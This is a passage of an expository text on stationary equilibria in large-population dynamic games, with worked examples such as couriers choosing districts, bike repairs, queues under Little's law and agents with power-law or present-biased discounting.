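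Their general conditions have the same two parts. The benefit of a higher state must vanish as the state grows, and actions that maximise immediate profit must make very high states fall on average. Both must hold uniformly over all population distributions. Together they give every response a "light tail", meaning that very high states are rare enough for a suitable average, such as that of x^p for state x and some power p, to be finite. The same bound on this average holds for all responses, so they lie in a compact convex set and the fixed-point theorem applies. Convexity comes either from randomising over finitely many actions or from assumptions that make the best action unique.

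Other models need similar limits on growth. If firms learn from competitors with better products, learning must not raise quality faster than quality depreciates. If they learn from their own production, experience must eventually fade faster than profitable production can replace it. In Hopenhayn's model, firms can also leave the industry. If productivity is unbounded, a stationary equilibrium exists exactly when a firm's expected lifetime output is finite.

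Buhai's *Wage Dispersion, On-the-Job Search, and Stochastic Match Productivity* (2025) applies the same definition to the labour market. The state is the surplus of a job, meaning its productivity compared with the worker's best alternative, and it changes randomly over time. Workers choose how hard to search and when to leave, while firms set wages. Their choices determine the distribution of jobs, which determines every worker's alternatives. Buhai proves existence under assumptions that include limits on how fast the model's coefficients can grow. In equilibrium, a job continues as long as its surplus stays above a threshold.

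### Real populations are finite

The equilibrium strategy for infinitely many couriers is still a good strategy when there are only 500. If all 500 use it, the share of good bikes typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points around one half, so the weekly premium varies by about €1.25. With 50,000 couriers, the premium varies by about 13 cents. Even a courier who knew the exact share each week could gain little by timing a €90 repair.

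Adlakha and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose all other players use the equilibrium strategy and their initial states are drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution. As the number of players grows, the most one player could gain by switching strategies, even to one that tracks every other player, goes to zero. The result requires a light-tail condition and continuity conditions on rewards and transitions.

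In their proof, the gain from switching is at most the sum of two errors, one from valuing the new strategy as if the population were constant and one from valuing the equilibrium strategy the same way. The equilibrium strategy is optimal against a constant population, so without these errors there would be no gain. Over any fixed number of periods, both errors vanish as the population grows, and later rewards contribute little because of discounting. The population therefore does not have to stay close to its equilibrium distribution forever.

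For a broad class of continuous-time games, Huang, Malhamé and Caines showed that a player's possible gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of players, so a population 100 times as large reduces it to a tenth. Djete and Touzi note in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) that most such results bound only the average gain, so a few players might still gain a lot. They prove bounds that hold for every player, regardless of initial state. Under weaker assumptions, their bounds cover only players whose initial states lie within a range that expands as the population grows.

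The approximation can fail when higher states bring increasing returns. If θ is at least one in the quality model, a firm may keep investing however far ahead it is, and a few firms may end up with most of the market. Their fluctuations would not average out, and their rivals would have good reason to watch them. Adlakha and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the approximation may still hold in such industries. But they cite examples by Weintraub and co-authors in which a stationary equilibrium exists but has no light tail and does not approximate equilibrium in the finite game.

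Pessimistic agents cause a different problem. In Wang's finite game, the worst case for one agent includes unfavourable moves by all the others, which can push the whole population away from the equilibrium distribution. Wang therefore needs an additional stability assumption for the approximation.

Even when the approximation works, it shows only that agents in a large finite game have little reason to deviate from a stationary equilibrium. The finite game may have other equilibria that are very different. Neumann cites a result by Doncel and co-authors that equilibria in which players react to the current distribution need not approach any equilibrium of the continuous model as the population grows. With finitely many players, one player's deviation still changes the distribution slightly, so the others can detect and punish it.

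### A constant distribution may never be reached

A population may never reach a stationary equilibrium even if one exists. Elokda and colleagues describe a game in which agents move in a repeating cycle regardless of the strategy or the distribution. For example, suppose all couriers switch between day and night shifts every Monday. The only distribution that stays the same from week to week has half of them on each shift. If 70% start on days, the share on days will alternate between 70% and 30% forever.

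This example depends on everyone moving at the same time. If each courier instead switches at random moments, once a week on average, the difference between the two shifts' shares of couriers shrinks by a factor of e² every week. A 70% share on days falls to about 53% after one week and continues to approach one half. Elokda and colleagues consider independent timing more natural in a large population, though it does not guarantee convergence in every game.

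Even if the population approaches a constant distribution, it may do so too slowly to matter. If a disease gives lasting immunity, the eventual distribution has no infections, but people need to decide what to do while the disease is spreading. A stationary equilibrium is much more informative about a courier fleet or an industry that has had time to settle.

Shocks that affect everyone at once prevent the distribution from settling. Suppose an occasional storm raises the chance that a good bike wears out that week from 20% to 60%. If half the bikes are good before the storm and couriers repair a fifth of the worn ones, only 30% are good afterwards. The premium for a good bike rises from €28 to about €39, so couriers should repair more often after a storm. A strategy that depends only on the courier's own bike is therefore no longer optimal, however large the fleet is.

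Bergin and Bernhardt's extension of the existence theorem to common shocks therefore lets the distribution change over time. In a 1995 paper, they also show that if the economy's rules stay the same and the shocks follow a Markov process, meaning the chances of the next shock depend only on the current one, the equilibria have a Markov form too. Agents can then base their decisions on current conditions instead of the full history, but those conditions include more than their own state.

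## Existence when waiting delays depend on everyone's choices

In the game with worn bikes, competition lowered a courier's weekly income, but every decision took exactly one week. When couriers choose between districts, competition instead makes their jobs longer, which delays their fees.

Li and colleagues study a general version of this game. A continuous mass m of agents chooses among n actions. Action i gives a reward r_i after a completion time τ_i(μ), which may depend on the whole population distribution μ = (μ_1, …, μ_n), and all agents discount at the same rate β. Besides couriers, the agents could be users choosing among servers that slow down under load, or drones sharing radio bands. In a stationary equilibrium, all agents use a stationary strategy that produces μ and is a best response to the completion times at μ.

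### Little's law

Let x_i be the rate at which agents carry out action i, measured in mass per unit of time. If the distribution is constant, agents start the action at the same rate as they finish it, and Little's law states that

μ_i = x_i·τ_i(μ).

Here μ_i includes agents who are waiting to start the action as well as those already carrying it out.

Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof for any period that begins and ends with an empty system. Suppose four couriers visit a district during one hour and stay for 10, 20, 30 and 30 minutes, a total of 90 minutes. Dividing this total by the 60 minutes in the hour gives the average number of couriers present, 1.5. Dividing it by the number of couriers gives the average stay, 22.5 minutes. Couriers arrive at a rate of 4/60 per minute, and 4/60 × 22.5 is also 1.5. In general, if N people spend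 a total time A in a system over a period of length T, then

A/T = (N/T)·(A/N).

The law holds because a person in a queue adds both to the number of people present and to the time people spend waiting. The proof doesn't depend on the order in which people are served or how regularly they arrive. Little also points out that the law holds separately for each class of people, so we can apply it to one action at a time.

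The whole population makes θ = Σ_j x_j choices per unit of time, so the share of choices that go to action i is

σ(i) = x_i/θ = (μ_i/τ_i(μ)) / Σ_j (μ_j/τ_j(μ)).

This is the only stationary strategy that can produce μ when all agents use it, so to find an equilibrium, we only need to find its distribution.

### How a queue sets the completion time

Suppose action i takes a constant execution time t_i and requires one unit of a resource, such as a restaurant order, that becomes available at rate b_i. If μ_i is below b_i·t_i, there is no queue. Agents then carry out the action at rate μ_i/t_i, which is below b_i. If μ_i is larger, they use up the whole supply, so x_i = b_i and Little's law gives a completion time of μ_i/b_i. The two cases combine into

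τ_i(μ) = max(t_i, μ_i/b_i).

In the North, for example, a queue forms only once there are more than 200 couriers, as we saw earlier.

The two formulas agree at μ_i = b_i·t_i, so the completion time is a continuous function of the mass. It is not a function of the rate, because once x_i reaches b_i the wait can have any length. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes the standard model of road traffic, in which a given number of drivers set out per hour and the travel time on each road depends on the rate of traffic there. In the couriers' game, by contrast, the number of agents is fixed and the rates depend on how long the agents wait.

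Execution times can also depend on the rate, for example if many couriers on the same streets slow each other down. If t_i(x_i) is continuous and rises with x_i, then x_i·t_i(x_i) rises too, so only one rate still fits a given mass. The queue model simplifies by treating agents as a fluid. If orders came at random moments, some couriers would wait even when there were fewer than 200.

### Two actions

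With two actions, μ_1 determines the whole distribution, because μ_2 = m − μ_1. Suppose that both completion times are positive and vary continuously with μ_1. Always choosing action i is worth V_i = r_i/(e^(βτ_i) − 1), so V_1 and V_2 are continuous too. Let g(μ_1) = V_1 − V_2. There are three possibilities:

- If g(0) ≤ 0, action 2 is at least as good as action 1 when everyone chooses action 2, so this is an equilibrium.
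- If g(m) ≥ 0, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose action 1.
- Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at m. By the intermediate value theorem, it is zero somewhere in between. Both actions are equally good there, so every strategy is a best response, including the one that produces this distribution.

In the example from the section on discounting, job 1 pays 1 and takes 1 unit of time, and job 2 pays 15 and takes 4. Suppose β = 1, b_1 = b_2 = 1 and m = 3. If everyone does job 2, neither job has a queue, and job 1 is worth 0.582 while job 2 is worth 0.280. If everyone does job 1, the queue raises the time job 1 takes to 3 units, and its value falls to 0.052, which is less than the value of job 2. The equilibrium must therefore lie between these two cases.

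Job 2 never has a queue, because a queue would require a mass of more than 4. Its value stays at 0.280, so agents must queue for job 1 until its value falls to the same level:

1/(e^(μ_1) − 1) = 15/(e^4 − 1).

The solution is μ_1 = 1.520.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of agents | 1.520 | 1.480 |
| Completion time | 1.520 | 4 |
| Rate | 1 | 0.370 |
| Share of agents | 51% | 49% |
| Share of choices | 73% | 27% |

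Agents choose job 1 nearly three times as often as job 2, but each job 2 occupies an agent for much longer, so at any moment the agents are split almost evenly between the jobs. If all agents instead chose job 1 with probability 0.51, matching that split, only about 20% of them would be engaged in it at any moment. There would be no queue for job 1, and it would be worth about twice as much as job 2, so this would not be an equilibrium.

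### Any number of actions

With more than two actions, a distribution is a list of several numbers, so the intermediate value theorem no longer applies directly. Li and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem instead.

For each distribution μ, let A*(μ) be the set of actions with the highest value V_i(μ). Let φ(μ) be the set of all distributions of the mass m that place agents only on actions in A*(μ). With three actions, the possible distributions form a triangle, and φ(μ) is a corner if one action is best, an edge if two tie for best, and the whole triangle if all three tie.

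The set of all distributions is nonempty, compact and convex. Each φ(μ) is nonempty because at least one of the finitely many actions is best. It is convex because if two distributions place nobody on an action, any average of them also places nobody on it.

To see that φ has a closed graph, suppose that μ^k converges to μ, that each ν^k belongs to φ(μ^k), and that ν^k converges to ν. Take any action i with ν_i > 0. For all large k, ν^k places agents on action i, so V_i(μ^k) ≥ V_j(μ^k) for every action j. The values are continuous because the completion times are continuous and positive, so V_i(μ) ≥ V_j(μ) in the limit. Therefore ν uses only actions that are best at μ, and it belongs to φ(μ).

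By Kakutani's theorem, some μ belongs to φ(μ). We can recover the strategy from Little's law, as σ(i) = (μ_i/τ_i(μ))/θ. It produces μ, and it uses only actions with the highest value at μ, so no other strategy does better, including any that depends on the date. This is a stationary equilibrium. The same reasoning in reverse shows that μ is an equilibrium distribution if and only if

r_i/(e^(βτ_i(μ)) − 1) ≥ r_j/(e^(βτ_j(μ)) − 1)

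for every action i with μ_i > 0 and every action j.

The original proof uses strategies to check that the graph is closed, and this step relies on the incorrect average of values mentioned earlier. Working directly with distributions avoids that formula.

Convexity is easier to show here than it was for couriers with worn bikes. In both cases, averaging two strategies does not average the distributions they produce. But here agents can move from any action to any other, so every distribution over the best actions comes from some strategy that uses only those actions, and the set of these distributions is convex.

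The proof requires positive completion times because V_i(μ) grows without bound as τ_i(μ) approaches zero. Continuity and compactness then guarantee a positive minimum completion time, so all the values are bounded.

**A proof without Kakutani's theorem.** The equilibrium condition is the same as in a one-shot game where each agent picks an action and receives V_i(μ). It resembles Wardrop's condition for road traffic, under which all routes in use take equally long and no unused route is faster. Correa and Stier-Moses describe how Beckmann and co-authors minimised a sum of integrals, one for each road, to prove that such traffic patterns exist.

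A similar method works for agents who discount if each completion time depends only on the mass engaged in that action, as in the queue model. Choose the distribution that maximises

Σ_i ∫₀^(μ_i) V_i(z) dz,

where V_i(z) is the value of action i when a mass z is engaged in it. Moving a little mass from action i to action j changes this sum by V_j − V_i per unit of mass. At the maximum no such move can increase it, so every action in use has the highest value. A maximum exists because the sum is continuous and the set of distributions is compact.

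**Agents with states.** Kakutani's theorem also covers agents whose options depend on a state, such as a courier's location, if there are finitely many states and actions. Let z(s, a) be the mass of agents who are in state s and engaged in action a, so that they complete it at rate z(s, a)/τ_sa(μ). A constant distribution requires agents to enter and leave each state at the same rate:

Σ_a z(s′, a)/τ_s′a(μ) = Σ_s Σ_a q(s′|s, a)·z(s, a)/τ_sa(μ).

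If we hold μ fixed on both sides, this equation is linear in z, so the solutions with total mass m that use only optimal actions form a convex set, as the frequencies did in the previous section. The set is nonempty because an optimal stationary strategy always has at least one constant distribution. The graph is closed because the completion times and the values in the Bellman equation are continuous.

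### The order in which actions fill up

In the queue model we can find the equilibrium directly. Assume that all rewards are positive, and let V_i⁰ = r_i/(e^(βt_i) − 1) be the value of action i when it has no queue. In equilibrium, all actions in use have the same value v, and V_i⁰ tells us how many agents choose each action:

- If V_i⁰ > v, agents queue for action i until its value falls to v. Its completion time is then ln(1 + r_i/v)/β, and the mass engaged in it is b_i times this.
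- If V_i⁰ = v, action i has no queue, and the mass engaged in it can be anything from 0 to b_i·t_i.
- If V_i⁰ < v, nobody chooses action i.

When v is above every V_i⁰, these rules assign no agents to any action. As v falls, the total mass of agents rises. Whenever v reaches one of the V_i⁰, it stays there while that action fills up, then continues to fall. The total mass takes every positive value exactly once, so each population size m has a single equilibrium value v. Actions come into use in decreasing order of V_i⁰.

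For the two jobs at β = 1, this gives:

| Total mass m | Mass in job 1 | Mass in job 2 | Value v | Choices going to job 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.582 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.287 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.520 | 1.480 | 0.280 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.520 | 3.480 | 0.280 | 53% |
| 8 | 2.679 | 5.321 | 0.074 | 50% |

A queue for job 1 begins to form at a mass of 1, but until the mass reaches 1.520, agents would rather wait for job 1 than start job 2 immediately. The next 4 units of mass all go to job 2, and the queue for job 1 stays the same. Once job 2 is also at capacity, both queues grow and agents carry out both jobs at the same rate.

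The food-delivery couriers follow the same pattern at their discount rate of ln 2 per hour. The first 216 or so all work in the North, where a queue forms once there are more than 200. The next 150 work in the South without queuing. Any more join queues in both districts, so 500 couriers split into 294 in the North and 206 in the South.

The discount rate can change the order in which actions fill up. In the corresponding rule from Li and colleagues, agents who care only about average rewards rank actions without queues by r_i/t_i. These agents would all do job 2 at a mass of 3. They would start doing job 1 only when the completion time of job 2 reached 15, which requires a mass of 15.

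### Jobs that share a resource

Li and colleagues assume that completion times are rate monotone as well as continuous: if agents carry out an action at a higher rate under one distribution than under another, its completion time is at least as long under the first. The queue model has this property because an action carried out below its maximum rate has no queue. Their results on stability and efficiency depend on rate monotonicity, but the existence proof does not use it.

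Rate monotonicity can fail when actions compete for the same resource. Suppose 200 riders of electric bikes share a station that supplies 100 charged batteries an hour. A short trip requires half an hour of riding and one battery, and a long trip requires three hours of riding and two batteries. If everyone makes short trips, they make 100 trips an hour, so by Little's law each trip takes two hours, including a 1.5-hour wait for the battery. A rider who chose a long trip would wait 1.5 hours for each of two batteries, so her trip would take six hours.

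When everyone switches from short trips to long ones, the total rate of long trips rises from 0 to 50 an hour, which is the most that riders can make. Yet each long trip takes four hours instead of six, with a wait of half an hour per battery, because riders on short trips come back for batteries much more often.

An equilibrium still exists, because the wait for a battery varies continuously with the number of riders on each kind of trip. For example, with a discount rate of β = 1 per hour and rewards of about 2.7 for a short trip and 148 for a long one, everyone making short trips is an equilibrium. Each rider then gets 0.426, while a single rider who switched to always making long trips would get 0.369.

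**How the wait depends on the distribution.** Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2020), in *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games*, describe the waiting as if agents collected tickets from a booth. If action i needs γ_i tickets and the wait per ticket is w, then τ_i = t_i + γ_i·w. For a given distribution μ, we can find all the rates at once by maximising

Σ_i (μ_i·ln x_i − t_i·x_i) subject to Σ_i γ_i·x_i ≤ b,

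where b is the rate at which the booth issues tickets. At the maximum, μ_i/x_i − t_i = γ_i·w for every action in use. Here w is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, meaning the rate at which the maximum would rise if b increased. Rearranging gives μ_i = x_i(t_i + γ_i·w), which is Little's law, so the multiplier is the wait per ticket. The function is strictly concave in the rates of the actions in use, so the solution is unique, and it varies continuously with μ.

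Courcoubetis and Dimakis state a lemma that extends this to any number of shared resources. The lemma holds for actions that someone uses, but it can fail for unused actions because their completion times can be discontinuous.

Suppose riders can also hire trailers, and the station supplies 100 batteries and 100 trailers an hour. One job needs a battery and a trailer, a second needs only a battery, and a third needs only a trailer. Each takes one hour once the rider has what she needs. If 300 riders all do the first job, each waits two hours in total, but nothing determines how much of that wait is for the battery. If a few riders switch to the other two jobs in equal numbers, the wait for a battery is about one hour. If twice as many switch to the trailer job as to the battery job, it is about 20 minutes. This holds however few riders switch, so the completion time of the battery job has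 no single limit as the number switching goes to zero.

We can still prove existence by first requiring at least a small mass ε to be engaged in each action. All the waits are then unique and continuous, and Kakutani's theorem gives a distribution in which any action with a mass above ε has the highest value. When a resource is in short supply, the mass waiting for it equals its supply rate times the wait per unit. This mass cannot exceed m, so the waits stay bounded as ε shrinks to zero, and the distributions and waits converge along a subsequence. In the limit, every action in use has the highest value, and each resource that an unused action would need has a wait. The limit is an equilibrium if we define an equilibrium to include those waits.

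### When a delay jumps

If completion times are not continuous, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose users choose between two servers that pay the same reward. Server 2 always takes 2 seconds. Server 1 takes 1 second if at most half of the users are on it; otherwise it switches to a slow mode and takes 3 seconds.

If at most half of the users are on server 1, it is faster than server 2, so everyone should choose it, but at least half are on server 2. If more than half are on server 1, it is slower, so nobody should choose it. Therefore, no distribution is an equilibrium, whatever the discount rate.

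The closed-graph condition fails. When the share on server 1 is slightly above one half, φ contains only the distribution with everyone on server 2. As the share falls to one half, these responses converge to that same distribution. But at exactly one half the only best response is server 1, so φ does not contain this limit.

An equilibrium reappears if the delay rises steeply instead of jumping. If server 1's completion time rises steadily from 1 to 3 seconds as its share goes from 50% to 51%, there is an equilibrium at 50.5%, where both servers take 2 seconds. With an even steeper rise, the equilibrium share is closer to 50%, but both servers still take 2 seconds. A queue avoids the problem in the same way, because when a district's couriers are delivering all its orders, the wait can take whatever value makes the couriers indifferent.

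The example also depends on treating each user as infinitely small. With 100 users, an even split is an equilibrium, because anyone who moved from server 2 to server 1 would be the 51st user there and would wait 3 seconds instead of 2. In the continuous model, a single user can move without triggering the slow mode.

This may explain an apparent conflict with a result for road traffic. Correa and Stier-Moses report that De Palma and Nesterov, who study generalisations and alternative definitions of traffic equilibrium, proved existence when delays are only lower semicontinuous. Server 1's delay is lower semicontinuous because it takes the lower value at each jump. The result can't hold for the definition used here, but it is consistent with one that accounts for how a move changes delays. If equilibrium only requires that no group of positive mass gains by moving together, then an even split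 between the servers is an equilibrium, because any group that joined server 1 would slow it down.

### Agents who do not discount

For agents who care about their average reward per unit of time, Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove existence without a fixed-point theorem, even when actions share resources. If everyone is of the same type, the equilibrium rates are those that maximise

m·ln(Σ_i r_i·x_i) − Σ_i t_i·x_i

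subject to the limits on resources. Let R = Σ_i r_i·x_i be the total reward per unit of time. At the maximum, m·r_i/R = t_i + w_i for every action in use, where w_i is the total wait for the resources that action i needs. Each of these actions therefore pays r_i/(t_i + w_i) = R/m per unit of time, which is exactly the average reward per agent. Unused actions pay no more than this.

In one of their examples, a mass of 2 travels repeatedly along either of two routes. A trip takes 1 unit of time on either route, plus any wait. Route 1 pays 2 but admits a mass of only 1 per unit of time, while route 2 pays 1 and has no limit. The function to maximise is

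2·ln(2x_1 + x_2) − x_1 − x_2, with x_1 ≤ 1.

The maximum is at x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, so everyone uses route 1. The wait on route 1 equals the multiplier on the limit on x_1, which is 1. Each agent earns 2 every 2 units of time, no more than she would earn on route 2. If the agents discounted at β = 1, some would switch to route 2, which gives its reward sooner, leaving a mass of 1.49 on route 1 and 0.51 on route 2.

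Their 2020 paper contrasts this proof with earlier ones for anonymous sequential games, which relied on compactness and gave no way to construct the equilibrium. The maximisation also shows that agents of a given type earn the same average reward in every equilibrium, provided they can earn something no matter how long the waits are.

Courcoubetis and Dimakis extended the method in 2023 to execution times that depend on how fast others carry out their actions. The term Σ_i t_i·x_i then becomes a convex function G(x) whose derivative with respect to each rate is the execution time of that action. If the execution times are smooth, such a function exists only if congestion is symmetric, meaning that raising the rate of action j lengthens action i by as much as the same increase in the rate of action i lengthens action j. This condition fails if, for example, heavy trucks slow down cars more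 than cars slow down trucks. The proof by Kakutani's theorem doesn't need symmetry, but it gives less information about how to find the equilibrium.

The 2020 paper gives an example with states in which ride-hailing drivers work in a row of three regions. Customers appear in each of the two outer regions at a rate of 1, and all want to go to the middle one. A trip between neighbouring regions takes 1 unit of time, with or without a customer. Customers from region 1 pay 2, and those from region 3 pay 1. If the mass of drivers is at most 2, they all serve region 1 without waiting. Between 2 and 4, they all still serve region 1 but have to queue. Between 4 and 6, the additional drivers serve region 3, and above 6 there are queues in both outer regions. If drivers discounted at rate β = 1 and received the fare at the end of the trip, they would start serving region 3 at a mass of about 2.62 instead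 of 4.

The maximisation doesn't apply directly to agents who discount. With average rewards, the completion times of the actions in use are proportional to their rewards. With exponential discounting, these times must equal ln(1 + r_i/v)/β, where v is the common value. Unless all the rewards are equal, the ratios between these times change with v, so no single function of the rates has the times as its derivatives.

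## When discounting is not exponential

An agent with power-law discounting values a reward r that arrives after time t at r·t^(−α), with α > 0. The rule r/t² from the earlier examples is the case α = 2. Li and colleagues study this rule because it lets an agent's ranking of two rewards reverse as both come closer. They also cite neuroscience evidence for hyperbolic discounting, which they treat as one kind of power law. Under this rule, whether a stationary equilibrium exists depends on α and on whether agents can revise their plans.

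### Starting with the short job

Let α = 2, and take the two jobs from before, without queues. Job 1 gives a reward of 1 after 1 unit of time, and job 2 gives a reward of 15 after 4 units. The table shows the value of doing job 1 a given number of times and then job 2 forever.

| Times job 1 comes first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.542 | 2.122 | 2.126 | 2.077 | 2.028 | 1.645 |

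At the start, doing job 1 four times is worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 = 1.424, while doing job 2 once, which takes the same time, is worth 15/16 = 0.938. After two rounds of job 1, the next four units of time are worth 0.241 if spent on job 1 and 15/36 = 0.417 if spent on job 2. The ranking changes because a reward at time 1 counts 16 times as much as one at time 4, but a reward at time 3 counts 4 times as much as one at time 6. Under exponential discounting, both ratios would be e^(3β).

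The best plan is to do job 1 twice and then job 2 forever, because from time 2 on, doing job 1 again always leaves the agent worse off. So no stationary strategy is a best response. Li and colleagues consider only stationary strategies that repeat one job because, they say, randomising can't do better. It can here, since choosing job 1 with probability 0.7 every time is worth about 1.78, but this is still well below 2.126, so their conclusion holds.

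Similar examples exist for every α above 1. Li and colleagues make the long job take N times as long as the short one and pay N^α − 1 times as much. Job 2 is the case where α = 2 and N = 4. Always doing the long job is then slightly worse than always doing the short one. If N is large enough, doing the short job N times and then the long one forever is better than either.

### Why a stationary equilibrium may not exist

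An equilibrium might still exist even if a best response to some population is not stationary, because congestion might lead to a different population. But Li and colleagues prove that for every α above 1, some game has no stationary equilibrium. Their argument applies to the 500 couriers from the first section. Each district has 10 orders a minute. A delivery in the North takes 20 minutes and pays €6, and one in the South takes 15 minutes and pays €4.

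If a stationary equilibrium existed, completion times would be constant, and each courier's strategy would be the best plan as judged at time 0. The part of the plan after any later date would also have to be the best continuation, still judged from time 0.

To find the best way to continue, Li and colleagues spread each reward evenly over the job that earns it. A job that starts at time T and ends at T′ adds

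(r/τ)·(T′ − T)·T′^(−α)

to the total. This is the area of a rectangle under the curve (r/τ)·x^(−α), as wide as the job is long. Two facts follow:

- If one job has a higher reward rate r/τ than all the others, it is the only one worth doing from some date on. The curve eventually becomes so flat that it hardly falls during a job, so the job with the highest curve adds the most area per unit of time.
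- If all jobs have the same reward rate but one is shorter than the others, only the shortest is worth doing. All the rectangles then lie under the same curve, and narrower ones leave less of the area uncovered.

A stationary strategy makes the same choices at every date, so if it is optimal, it must follow these rules from the start. This leaves three possibilities for the couriers:

- If everyone works in the North, a job there takes 50 minutes and pays €7.20 an hour. A courier could earn €16 an hour in the South.
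- If everyone works in the South, they earn €4.80 an hour. A courier could earn €18 an hour in the North.
- If couriers work in both districts, the two jobs must have the same reward rate and take equally long. They would then have to pay the same fee, but one pays €6 and the other €4.

None of these is an equilibrium for any α above 1. If both districts paid the same fee, 250 couriers in each would be an equilibrium, because every job would take 25 minutes and all plans would be worth the same.

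### Slow discounting

If α is 1 or less, the values of rewards received at regular intervals add up to infinity, so Li and colleagues compare plans by how fast their totals grow. An agent who always does a job with reward r and completion time τ accumulates about (r/τ)·T^(1−α)/(1−α) by time T if α is below 1, and about (r/τ)·ln T if α equals 1. The total from a plan that uses several jobs cannot grow faster than the total from always doing the job with the highest r/τ, so always doing that job is a best response.

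The existence proof for exponential discounting then still works when r_i/τ_i(μ) replaces r_i/(e^(βτ_i(μ)) − 1), because the new ratio also varies continuously with the population. The equilibria are the same as without discounting, so 300 couriers work in the North and 200 in the South.

This result depends on treating two plans as equal whenever their totals grow at the same rate, even if one is always ahead. At the 300–200 split, both jobs pay €12 an hour, but a job takes 30 minutes in the North and 20 in the South. For α = 1, with time in hours, a courier who always works in the South gets ahead of one who always works in the North by about 12·ln 1.5 ≈ 4.9, and stays ahead forever. If couriers cared about such a lead, they would all choose the South at this split, and the argument about rectangles would then rule out a stationary equilibrium for every α between 0 and 1 as well.

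### Commitment, naivety and foresight

In the model of Li and colleagues, an agent chooses her whole plan at time 0, measures every delay from that time, and never revises the plan. For the two jobs at α = 2, she does job 1 twice and then job 2 forever.

Another agent might make a new plan after each job, measuring delays from the present and expecting to follow that plan. Economists call such an agent naive. Her best plan is always to start with job 1 and switch to job 2 soon, so she keeps doing job 1 and never switches. She earns 1 per unit of time in the long run, compared with 3.75 for the agent who commits.

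A sophisticated agent also makes new plans but foresees that she will do so. Strotz suggested treating her as a series of selves, each of whom controls only the current choice. Phelps and Pollak used this idea in 1968 to study saving by successive generations, and Laibson applied it to individual consumers in 1997. In equilibrium, no self can gain by changing her choice, given what the later selves will do.

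In the two-job example, the only stationary equilibrium among the selves is always to do job 1. Whatever stationary strategy the later selves follow, job 1 gives the current self 1 instead of the 15/16 from job 2, and it brings every later reward three time units sooner. The sophisticated agent therefore behaves like the naive one. She would gain from binding her later selves, but foresight alone does not let her do that.

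The equilibrium fails to exist because the agents' best choice depends on the time since the start. Time inconsistency is sometimes blamed, but the agents in the proof commit at time 0 and never act on their inconsistency. Agents who make a new plan each time they choose always choose at delay zero, so their best choice doesn't depend on the time since the start.

Sophisticated couriers have a stationary equilibrium whenever α is above 1 and the completion times τ_i(μ) are positive and continuous. Given a strategy σ for later selves and a population μ, let F_i(σ, μ) be the value to a courier of choosing action i now. This value is continuous because the sum of later rewards converges. We map each (σ, μ) to the set of pairs whose strategy uses only actions with the highest F_i and whose distribution puts mass on action i in proportion to σ(i)τ_i(μ). This map satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's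 theorem, so it has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium both among the selves and across the population.

At α = 2, this puts about 271 couriers in the North and 229 in the South, and each courier tosses a fair coin before every order. Naive couriers settle at almost the same split. The North then pays about €13.30 an hour and the South about €10.50. A naive courier who picks the South therefore plans to work only in the North afterwards, but half the time her next order is in the South again.

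### Present bias

Economists usually study the problem of successive selves using quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A reward in the current period has weight 1, and a reward t periods away has weight κδ^t, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and κ, between 0 and 1, measures present bias. If κ is below 1, an agent gives extra weight to the present but discounts exponentially between any two later periods.

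Suppose a courier with a worn bike can pay €90 for a repair, and a good bike earns her an extra €101 a week. As before, a good bike wears out with probability 0.2 each week and δ = 0.9. Let κ = ½. If her later selves always repair, a good bike next week is worth €162 more than a worn one under exponential discounting. To her present self, that difference is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 162 = €73, less than the €90 cost, so she leaves the repair to next week. If her later selves never repair, the difference is €361, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 361 = €162 to her now, so she repairs the bike this week.

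Therefore, no stationary strategy without randomisation is an equilibrium. If every self repairs with probability ½, the gain from having a good bike next week is exactly €200, which the current self values at €90. Each self is then indifferent between repairing and not repairing, so repairing with probability ½ is an equilibrium. Without present bias, the courier would always repair.

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove that a stationary equilibrium without deliberate randomisation exists if the utility of each action is subject to random shocks. Their sophisticated agent has finitely many actions and ordinary states, and she sees a new shock for each action before choosing in each period. The shocks have a continuous distribution, so ties between actions have probability zero.

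The proof starts with a list of the probabilities that later selves choose each action in each state. These determine the value of each action to the current self, and the shocks turn the values into a new list of probabilities. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. If the price of the courier's repair varied slightly around €90 from week to week, she would repair whenever it was below some cutoff, which would be in about half of all weeks.

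The equilibrium need not be unique. Abbring and colleagues point out that an earlier paper cited Peeters (2004) for the existence of such an equilibrium, but Peeters assumed finitely many states and needed randomisation.

### Present bias in a large population

The existence proof by Elokda and colleagues for large populations needs only one change to cover sophisticated agents with present bias. We still compute the value V(s) of each state with the ordinary discount factor δ, but the current self values action a at

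Q(s, a) = r(s, a, μ) + κδ·Σ_s′ q(s′|s, a, μ)·V(s′).

Q is still continuous, and any mixture of best actions is still optimal, so Kakutani's theorem applies. In the original fleet, the premium is €56 × (1 − g), where g is the share of good bikes. Without present bias, half the bikes are good, and couriers repair a fifth of the worn ones each week. With κ = 0.8, they repair only about a tenth, and the share of good bikes falls to a third.

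The proof is harder with a continuum of states. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Existence of Relaxed Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Mean Field Games*, study agents whose states move continuously, driven by their actions and random noise. Each self lasts only an instant, so her choice alone has no effect. An equilibrium therefore requires that any gain from changing the strategy for a short time ε become negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks.

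Their proof maps each pair of a strategy and a population path to the strategies that are best for every self, together with the path that the original strategy would produce. They allow randomised strategies to get convexity, then apply the Fan-Glicksberg fixed-point theorem.

Two strategies count as close if their averages over times and states are close, which makes the set of strategies compact. In the example of the two firms that coordinated on the digits of a random number, such averages did not show whether the firms' choices matched. This does no harm here, because an agent's reward and movement depend on her own action and the population as a whole, not on whether she matches a particular opponent. The noise also smooths the population, which helps make its path vary continuously with the strategy.

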